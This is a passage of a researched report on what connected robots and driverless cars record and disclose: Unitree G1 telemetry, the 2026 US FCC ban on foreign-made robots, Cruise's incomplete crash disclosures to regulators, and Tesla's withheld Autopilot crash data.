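The two reports give the data rate as 1.03 megabits a second to the main server and 0.39 to the other. That is enough for low-quality video, so the figure makes the wider suspicion look plausible. But the full report also gives the total for the ten minutes, which was 187,378 bytes to the main server. The average follows directly:

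187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits a second

This is about 0.0025 megabits a second, roughly 1/400 of the stated rate. At the stated rate of 1.03 megabits a second, the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes. That rate may be the connection's speed during a short burst, which network tools commonly report, but it cannot be the average.

The correction weakens the case for hidden audio and video. Speech at the quality of a mobile call takes roughly 12,000 bits a second, so ten minutes would need about 900,000 bytes, nearly five times what the main server received. Even low-resolution video needs far more. The robot was therefore almost certainly not streaming ordinary sound or pictures to that server during the capture, though it could have sent a written transcript or a minute or two of recorded speech. The second server received only 27,301 bytes. Neither total includes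 the chat program's connection.

At one report every 300 seconds, ten minutes should contain two or three reports, or at most about 14,000 bytes, which is less than the recorded total. The rest could be connection overhead, more frequent messages, or data the robot had sent before the ten minutes began. A full log of message times and sizes would be enough to identify the cause.

### What the receiver does with the data

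Nobody outside Unitree has shown what happens to the reports after they arrive. Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1 an espionage platform, partly because Chinese law can oblige companies to give the authorities access to data. This legal risk is a reason for a defence laboratory to keep the robot out, but it is not evidence that anyone has used the data for spying. Battery temperatures and motor readings are clearly useful for diagnosing faults.

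Other makers collect similar information. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* lists what the company's robot dog sends when it has an internet connection, including its serial number, how far it has walked, how often it has fallen, and an outline of the maps it has made. Customers can switch off this data collection on Enterprise robots but not on the Explorer model. A buyer can at least read the list before deciding, although checking that it is complete would take the kind of work Alias did.

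Machine readings can still be sensitive. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment from a robotics and informatics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, notes that motor and motion data collected over a long period can reveal how people use a robot and, indirectly, the layout of the rooms it works in. For example, a competitor with a year of joint angles from a factory might be able to work out when the shifts change.

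### Unitree's answer

Unitree responded on September 29, 2025, with a general statement about security flaws and "network-related issues" in its robots. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and customers must authorise any internet connection. A connected robot then sends basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own region. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

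Alias's and Unitree's accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Health status" could cover most of the message that Alias printed, though a list of every running program hardly fits the term. Alias found that the connections started automatically, but a robot can only reach a server if somebody has already put it on a network. If Unitree counts entering a Wi-Fi password as authorisation, both accounts can be true. Few owners would understand it that way, and Unitree came close to admitting this when it promised to improve its permission settings to avoid "misunderstandings".

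Alias and Unitree disagree about where the servers are. Alias places them in China. The settings it found on the robot list one server address for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account somewhat better, but a server's name does not prove where it is located. Even if the servers are in Singapore, the Chinese authorities might still be able to demand data from a company based in China.

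An earlier dispute makes Unitree's statements less credible. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog, through which strangers could watch its owners. Unitree replied that this was a vulnerability and that hackers had illegally obtained the key to an outside company's cloud service, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. As with the locks in the Newag trains, the software shows that this access was possible but not whether its developers intended it.

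### How far the evidence goes

CIIRC warns that public evidence on the G1 rests mainly on the two Alias reports, which surveys and advisories have cited, and that nobody has replicated the findings widely across firmware versions. The evidence is even narrower because both reports have the same author and rely on the same ten-minute recording. Ten advisories that cite them add no new observations.

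Alias also has a commercial interest in the findings. Both reports argue that robots need "Cybersecurity AI", the name of the company's own software, and European innovation funding helped pay for the software's development. This interest is a good reason to distrust the reports' most dramatic language. It is a weaker reason to doubt the captured message, which is specific and which Unitree's statement partly corroborates. The claim that connected G1s reported to company servers in September 2025 is reasonably well supported, though only by one study and Unitree's partial admission.

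The closest thing to a replication in 2026 involved a different robot. In May, Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber who investigates security, bought a Unitree robot dog to guard his chickens. He concluded that it was secretly sending encrypted data to Chinese servers, according to Gizmodo's *Man Finds Robot Dog Is Bad at Protecting His Chickens*. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, adds that the traffic appeared whenever the software found no sign that anyone was watching.

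If Posch's description is right, this is more troubling than anything Alias reported, because software that behaves well under observation would defeat ordinary monitoring much as Volkswagen's did. But the behaviour could also be innocent, since well-designed programs often send no data over an intercepted connection in case the interceptor is an attacker. Passive recording at the router would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the robot has no obvious way to detect it. Neither account identifies what the dog sent.

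In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published about three months of work on the G1. Laflamme was looking for ways to take control of the robot, not measuring what it routinely sends, so the work neither confirms nor refutes the Alias findings. Unitree's response suggests that the company has become more receptive to reports of security flaws. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. A year earlier, when other researchers reported a Bluetooth flaw, Unitree told them that a fix might take years, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public vulnerability notice. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree then stopped replying.

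An independent audit could resolve most of the dispute. Humanoid Guide knew of no such audit in September 2026, two months after the United States put Unitree on a national-security list.

### What stops an owner from checking

The robot's settings files, which name the servers and the programs to run, are encrypted, so an owner cannot simply open them and change a server address. If the owner stops the reporting program, a supervising program restarts it. Other protections make it hard to watch the software as it runs.

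Automatic restarts are normal in machines that have to keep working, and a humanoid may fall over if the wrong program crashes. Encrypted settings keep out thieves and rivals. Mayoral-Vilches therefore reads too much into these measures in taking them as a sign that Unitree expected owners to try to switch off surveillance and meant to prevent it. The same report gives the G1's security a B+ and describes it as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. But these measures shut out the owner as well as intruders. Unitree could have kept them all and still let owners turn off the telemetry.

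The warranty discourages owners from inspecting the inside of the robot. Under Unitree's *Terms & Policies*, they lose it if they open the shell, take the robot apart or modify it without permission. The warranty lasts eight months on the basic G1 and eighteen on the EDU, so a new owner who repeated Alias's teardown would risk having to pay for any repair.

A software update could also change what the robot sends, and even a repair is hard to confirm. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that when Laflamme published, nobody had publicly verified a G1 EDU firmware release that fixed the flaws. Owners also cannot be entirely sure that an update comes from Unitree. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, warns that an outsider could alter the company's update packages, although no public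 method was known for installing one without the owner's knowledge.

Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." That is roughly true of reading the robot's messages, but an owner can learn a good deal from their size alone. Twelve status reports an hour come to about 55 kilobytes, while an hour of phone-quality speech would take about 5,400 kilobytes, and video many times more. An owner could record traffic at the router for a week, with the robot in an empty room on some days and among people talking on others, and any continuous audio or video would stand out at once.

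The test would miss conversations sent as text, because a transcript of an hour's conversation, at 150 words a minute, is around 50 kilobytes, about the same size as the status reports. It would also miss recordings that the robot stored and sent later, or sent only under some condition that did not arise that week. The owner would have to repeat the test after every update.

### What an owner can do instead

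An owner who cannot find out what data the robot sends can still limit where the data goes. CIIRC considers three ways to do this and recommends an isolated network for most organisations. The robot gets its own section of the network, with no direct route to the internet. A firewall blocks all traffic by default, and approved traffic passes through an intermediate server that logs it. A nearby computer can run the speech and vision models that would otherwise need the cloud.

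A firewall leaves most of the robot's functions working, but it needs extra equipment and somebody competent to run it. A university may have such a person, but a small firm or household probably doesn't. If the owner allows connections to Unitree's servers for updates, the robot may also be able to send status reports through them.

Keeping the robot offline gives the strongest assurance against leaks over the internet. Mayoral-Vilches considers complete isolation the only guaranteed protection for truly sensitive sites, but accepts that it defeats many of the reasons for buying the robot. The owner loses remote management and any feature that depends on the cloud, and may lose some of the diagnostic and calibration tools in Unitree's app. The robot also stops receiving security fixes, which matters because an attacker standing nearby can exploit its known Bluetooth flaws without the internet.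 IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches also advises owners to disable Bluetooth.

Replacing or modifying the firmware would in principle give the owner real control, but it is the hardest option because the owner has to get past the protections described above and then maintain the result. CIIRC expects anyone who tries it to need long-term software development and repair skills in-house, and to lose the warranty, the official app, over-the-air updates and some maintenance functions. Unitree also warns owners about damage from custom software. A mistake in the modified firmware could make the 35-kilogram robot hit someone.

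## The United States' 2026 restriction on foreign-made robots

Few households could run the kind of isolated network that CIIRC recommends, and the US government has taken a blunter approach. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications equipment, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market unless they receive special approval. Whether the ban applies depends on where a robot is built and how much of the cost of its parts is American, not on what it records or transmits.

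### How the Covered List works

Almost every electronic device emits radio energy, so it needs FCC authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell it in the United States. The Covered List, which Congress created in 2020, identifies equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC cannot authorise new equipment on the list. The early entries named companies, starting with Huawei and ZTE in 2021. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added categories of foreign products, beginning with drones and consumer routers.

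The FCC must update the list when national security authorities send it a determination, and it cannot choose the entries itself. On July 27, a body of officials convened by the White House sent the determination on robots. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the body is unnamed.

The officials gave two reasons, which the FCC repeats in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). The first is security. Attackers could use a robot's network connection to interfere with its data or movements, and hostile actors could use the data it collects to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The second is dependence on foreign suppliers, who could cut off deliveries when it suited them. This second reason is unrelated to hidden behaviour,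 since it would apply equally to a foreign robot whose code was entirely public.

### Which robots count

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the definition. An "advanced robotic device" moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. It must also have all of the following:

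- a sensor that can perceive its surroundings;
- a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second;
- software, on the robot or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. This includes firmware and the weights of learned models.

The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs, pavement delivery robots and most robot vacuums and lawn mowers. The FCC later confirmed that it can include factory vehicles that follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. The definition excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry), underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

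The network threshold of 200 kilobits per second is a poor measure of what a robot could leak. A robot with a 100-kilobit-per-second connection could stream a household's conversations all day and still fall outside the definition. This probably matters little in practice, because ordinary Wi-Fi is much faster than the threshold.

The restriction takes its definition of "foreign-produced" from a rule on government purchasing. A robot is domestic only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The place of design does not matter, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out, and neither does the origin of the software, unless the maker needs an exemption.

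A robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 worth of components counts as foreign if $6,400 worth are American. If $6,600 worth are American, it counts as domestic, even if a Chinese company owns the factory and writes the firmware. An imported $50 cellular modem is only 0.5% of the total, but it might be all an intruder needs to reach the robot. Since October 13, a separate rule has barred devices containing certain chips and other "logic-bearing components" from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. The rule does not cover parts from foreign robot makers that the list does not name.

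### What remains legal

Shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before July 28, and people can keep using robots they own. The ban also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). American companies may import small numbers of banned robots to develop their own products, as Adam Chan, the FCC's national security counsel, explained in ChinaTalk's *FCC’s Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026). Chan added that the FCC has recently given itself the power to ban some already authorised models too, so the older models may not stay exempt indefinitely.

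Makers of the older models cannot change the hardware without a waiver. Intel received the first waiver for a robot on October 22. It lasts a year and covers automated vehicles already working in Intel's factories. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that even the nature of the changes is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they affect security.

Software is under looser control. The FCC's rules would have blocked even security patches, so on the day of the listing it waived them for software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029. Some robots need such patches. The federal cybersecurity agency has found security flaws in two Eufy vacuum models, for example, and Eufy recommends that owners install newer firmware. But the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows all updates that keep a device working,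 and minor changes generally require no filing. A foreign maker can therefore still alter thousands of robots in American homes remotely, probably without telling the FCC what it changed. If the danger is remote control by a foreign company, the waiver leaves much of that danger in place.

### What an applicant has to disclose

A maker can ask the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, for a conditional approval that exempts a new robot from the list. Applications must arrive by January 1, 2028. Steptoe lists what they must contain:

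| Subject | Information required |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Parent companies and affiliates; anyone holding 5% or more; directors' nationalities; foreign government influence or funding |
| Supply chain | A full parts list; the country of origin of the components, design and software; who owns the intellectual property and who handles updates; dependence on single suppliers |
| Move to the United States | A dated plan for American production, with planned investment, hiring and factory space |

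Only two items on the list, the origin of the software and the party responsible for updates, bear on how the robot might behave. The list does not include source code, the servers the robot contacts, the data it sends or the results of any security test, so an applicant could complete it without revealing whether its robot transmits audio. The department says it will assess national security risks, and it may well ask some applicants for more information.

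Chan said his understanding was that the government did not want to grant broad exemptions for production abroad, even to a company that "doesn't pose any major national security risks" through its ownership or cybersecurity. Such a company still needs a plan to move production.

The first approval, on September 9, went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. The next went to an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more approvals from October, including a floor-cleaning robot from the Californian company Matic and every automated guided vehicle made by South Korea's T-Robotics. Four of the five companies are American, so the ban affects more than foreign-controlled businesses.

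Reviews now take 24 days on average across all product categories, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). Dragon Sector needed months to work out the conditions in the Newag trains' software. Having the maker's source code would make the job easier, but 24 days is still little time for a thorough examination. The FCC reports that the 71 companies approved so far have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs, but these figures don't show whether the approved products are more secure than the rest.

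The robot approvals have no end date. They remain valid as long as the company follows its production plan, subject to "updated vetting of the products". That vetting could in principle catch a harmful update, but it is unclear what it involves or how often it happens.

### The vacuum cleaner incident

The officials' evidence includes a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a remote actor who gained access to robots inside American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Chan recalled that somebody playing with a drone from DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, had gained access to many robot vacuums, but said he might have the details wrong.

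A man named Azdoufal probably gained access to thousands of other people's DJI vacuums. According to AI CERTs, he was reverse-engineering his own vacuum with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, which logged in to DJI's cloud service with that vacuum's credential. The service should have limited him to his own device, but he collected more than 100,000 messages from about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. Including other DJI products, more than 10,000 devices were exposed. This account is also second-hand, though much more specific. If its figures are right, well under 7,000 of the vacuums were in American homes.

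The incident supports the officials' concern about surveillance, since a stranger with no special access could reach robots in other people's homes. It does not show that DJI or the Chinese government was spying on anyone. The fault was in how a cloud service checked permissions, so building the vacuums in Texas would not have fixed it, and an American company could make the same mistake. An owner found the fault by reverse-engineering his own vacuum's software, the kind of work for which Newag is suing Dragon Sector.

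### Judging a robot by where its maker builds it

The case for exclusion rests largely on the limits of testing. Outsiders cannot rule out a hidden trigger in a closed robot, and even a complete inspection would cover only the version they inspected. Decode39, which supports tougher controls, argues that whoever writes a robot's firmware decides how the robot turns a request into movement. A foreign government may be able to give orders to the company that writes the firmware, and American courts may be unable to stop it. Waiting for proof of misuse could also be expensive. Chan points to the American telephone networks that had to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment after coming to depend on it, and argues that robots are easiest to replace now, while there are few of them.

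Chan also defends the rule's simplicity. If the FCC named particular companies, they could sell through others. The FCC is already investigating drone firms that may have relabelled banned equipment. A more precise rule might take years to write, and the market would have changed by then.

Most of these arguments, though serious, apply to any closed vendor stack. An American company's robot can also contain a hidden trigger, and the company can also change the robot overnight. Foreign robots differ only in that a foreign government has power over their makers, and the ban is a poor match for that risk. It covers Husqvarna's Swedish mowers and Matic's Californian floor cleaner, while a Chinese company could avoid it by building in the United States with enough American parts. Chan said Unitree could do this, though he expected foreign companies to struggle at first to meet the 65% requirement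 and noted that the government has other tools for screening foreign investment.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars fits the concern better. It restricts software and connectivity hardware linked to China or Russia, wherever the manufacturer builds the car. The Body Problem's *Designed In* proposes the same approach for home robots and humanoids, restricting only the parts that connect the robot to the outside world. This would cover the $50 modem that barely affects the cost test. It would still not regulate what an American maker's own software does.

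Aii's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026), published the month before the ban, goes further, arguing that the risk depends on what a robot perceives, where the data goes and what records result, and that these all follow from the robot's job, not from "who built it". That seems too strong, because two identical robots inspecting the same power station pose different risks if one maker has to hand its data to a hostile government. A robot's origin is reasonable evidence about who could misuse it, but a poor substitute for finding out what the robot does.

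A robotics bill in Congress comes closer to a technical test than the FCC's ban does. According to LexBlog, the bill could exempt a system that someone has modified so that it can no longer exchange data with a listed foreign entity and poses no cybersecurity risk. An agency head would decide whether the changes were sufficient. A Unitree G1 might qualify if it could no longer send the status reports it transmits every five minutes, but that change would not affect its status under the FCC's ban.

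China's government regards the ban as an attack on Chinese companies. Its commerce ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the measures and threatened to "resolutely retaliate", according to KSL's *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers. Chan replied that the rule treats every country alike. Its wording does, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to target Chinese technology. Chinese robotics companies were still assessing the effects in early August, according to Chen's *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (2026). Unitree does not appear to have commented publicly.

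The charge of protectionism has some merit because foreign makers must promise to manufacture in the United States to get an exemption. On October 28 President Trump also raised the possibility of tariffs on imported robots, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026). Chan rejects the distinction between industrial policy and security, arguing that a country that cannot make its own robots is vulnerable to whoever supplies them. He may be right, but securing the supply of robots does not help owners find out what their robots record.

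The FCC is also preparing a cybersecurity label for smart-home products, which might eventually help buyers of robot vacuums, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). But the label is voluntary, so a maker with something to hide could choose not to apply.

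## Driverless-car crashes: who holds the record and who may read it

Makers of driverless cars have less choice about disclosure than makers of robot vacuums. Since 2021 the federal government has required them to report crashes, and a crash on a city street also tends to leave witnesses, a police file and an injured person who has a lawyer. But the car itself usually makes the most detailed record, which goes straight to the company. Everyone else depends on the company to disclose the record's contents and sometimes its existence.

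In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise had a video of this but did not mention the dragging when it briefed state and federal safety regulators the next day. After a woman was killed in a crash in Florida, Tesla told her family that it did not have the crash data, although the data had been on its servers since the night she died.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

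Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in San Francisco. Almost everything publicly known about what happened inside one of its cars during a crash on October 2, 2023, comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

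At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, and a human-driven Nissan was in the next lane. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
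|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph. | It predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane, and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic stops her in the Nissan's lane. | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan could meet, but it does not consider a collision between them. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. | A camera records the impact. Within a second the software stops tracking her reliably. |
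| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. | It does not brake, and the speed rises slightly. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi reaches 19.1 mph. | It commands braking and steering because something occupies the road. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. | It classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. | It starts a pull-over 0.05 seconds later. |
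| 5.8 | The robotaxi is dragging her, at up to 7.7 mph. | It registers wheel slip, which her legs are causing, and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on. | |

The Nissan's driver fled, and without that first collision the robotaxi would not have hit anyone. But Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, before the Nissan was involved. It sped up because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the robotaxi arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

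The dragging resulted from a safety feature. After a collision, the software was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", here by pulling over so as not to block traffic. The car should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but the software had recorded a side impact. It had also misjudged the car's position and did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not cut it short. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as part of a person.

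Remote assistants in Arizona had sound and pictures from the car within five seconds of the impact, but that was too late to prevent the pull-over. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the assistants or anyone else at Cruise did.

A witness could have described the two stops and the dragging, but not the false detection of a side impact or the position error that made the car move. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an investigator looking only for broken parts or programming mistakes would have found nothing. The car worked as designed, in a situation its designers had not planned for. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

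Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain regulators' trust. The sequence of events is probably still reliable, because much of it embarrasses Cruise. However, Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and nobody outside the company can check the redacted parts.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise began giving out parts of the record within hours. Police followed the robotaxi back to a Cruise facility and agreed not to impound it in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. The video showed the collision but not the dragging.

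Evidence of the dragging accumulated overnight. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road. The complete recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28. At 3:45 an engineer wrote in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first official briefing.

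Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that regulators received this clip, but the desire to correct the reports also shaped the briefings on October 3.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
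|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The full video, which stopped at the impact; a complete copy followed at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Disputed | No |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video | Yes |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which permits paid rides | Nothing; employees say it declined an offer to see the video | No, according to the commission |
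| Journalists | A video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman | No |

Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. During the NHTSA meeting, the presenter paused it at the impact and never restarted it, and the internet connection was poor. The officials asked whether the car's sensors and remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian, and the presenter said yes. Somebody then said that the last thing anyone would want is for the car to move with a person underneath. Accounts differ on who said it first, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had done this.

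The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, but most of the Cruise employees present remember it being played in full. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played the full video but that the connection may well have hidden the dragging. The DMV had no copy to check. It asked for one on October 10, and three days later Cruise showed it a different recording, without the camera angles that gave the clearest view of the pull-over. Cruise uploaded the original only after officials objected. By contrast, NHTSA had received the file on October 3 and found the dragging by watching its own copy.

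Federal rules also required written reports one, ten and thirty days after the crash, covering events before, during and after the collision. A paralegal drafted the first, which a deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve. Cruise filed it about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, but left out the dragging. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. In the third, filed on November 3 after pressure from GM, it disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward.

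The consequences came one at a time:

- On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It gave two grounds: the car's behaviour, and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over.
- In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, ten other employees who had been involved in briefing regulators also left, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce.
- The utilities commission could have imposed a fine of $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000 instead, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500 in 2024.
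- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

The fines come to about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a company that had cost GM billions. Losing the permits harmed the company much more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

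Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. To its credit, the report includes evidence against its own conclusion. One employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that they were lucky the officials had not asked about the car moving. Cruise's later admission makes it hard to maintain that the company did not intend to mislead regulators in its written reports, though a bad connection may still explain part of what happened in the meetings.

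### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

Cruise never denied having a video. In the Tesla case, the family had to prove that the record existed.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot controls the steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

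Tesla's cars handle the data from such a crash automatically. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and the trial evidence describe the steps:

1. The Autopilot computer packs its data into one file, called a collision snapshot. It includes camera video, messages from the car's internal network and readings from the event data recorder, a device that stores basic measurements such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash.
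2. The car compresses the file and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network.
3. Tesla's server confirms receipt, and the car marks its own copy for deletion.
4. The server unpacks the file and spreads the contents across Tesla's storage. Staff can search for them by the identity number of the car's computer or by a number for the trip.

Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented" video that shows what the system detected and what path it planned. The Model S sent its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile account based on the trial transcripts. From then on, Tesla had the only easily readable copy.

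The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, David Riso, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. Tesla sent Riso call logs and the owner's manual, among other things, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

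Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. It said it had searched for the two identity numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the file.

In the summer of 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the highway patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data from wrecked Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Greentheonly objected strongly, because starting it could trigger updates that overwrote the evidence. Deleting a file usually only frees its space for reuse, so the contents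 survive until new data overwrites them.

The two sides eventually agreed on a safer method, in which specialists copied the memory chip bit by bit, including the areas that the computer treated as empty. In October greentheonly opened the copy on a laptop and within minutes found the crash data, along with confirmation that Tesla's server had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

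The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. Bloom refused in April 2025. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld anything, and ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering the data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". But a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken deliberate action to delete the copy in the company's central database.

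The judge had read the depositions, so her finding deserves weight. But the plaintiffs could not have told an honest mistake from a cover-up, because only Tesla could search its servers. They were preparing for trial without the snapshot. They got it because the police had kept two damaged computers for five years and a hobbyist knew how to read them.

### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that Autopilot was on and gave no urgent warning to take over. It also showed that the car detected the parked SUV about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, that was roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that other logs showed the radar registering the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds before impact. Their forensic engineer, Alan Moore, said map data in the car also marked the area as one where Autopilot's steering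 should be restricted.

Both sides claimed the record supported them. The plaintiffs said the system had enough information to warn McGee but didn't. Smith told the jury that the video was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Both readings could be right, since the car could have been badly designed even if McGee was mainly at fault, which McGee more or less accepted.

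On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million for Tesla's share of the harm and $200 million as punishment. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blames the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding in the dark with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It says no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that punishing a company for adding safety features will discourage others from adding them. It also argues that the dispute over the data should never have reached the jury. This last argument has some force, because what Tesla did with a file after the crash cannot have caused the crash. But the jurors had to decide how far to trust Tesla's account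 of its technology, and they could reasonably want to know that its account of the data had been wrong.

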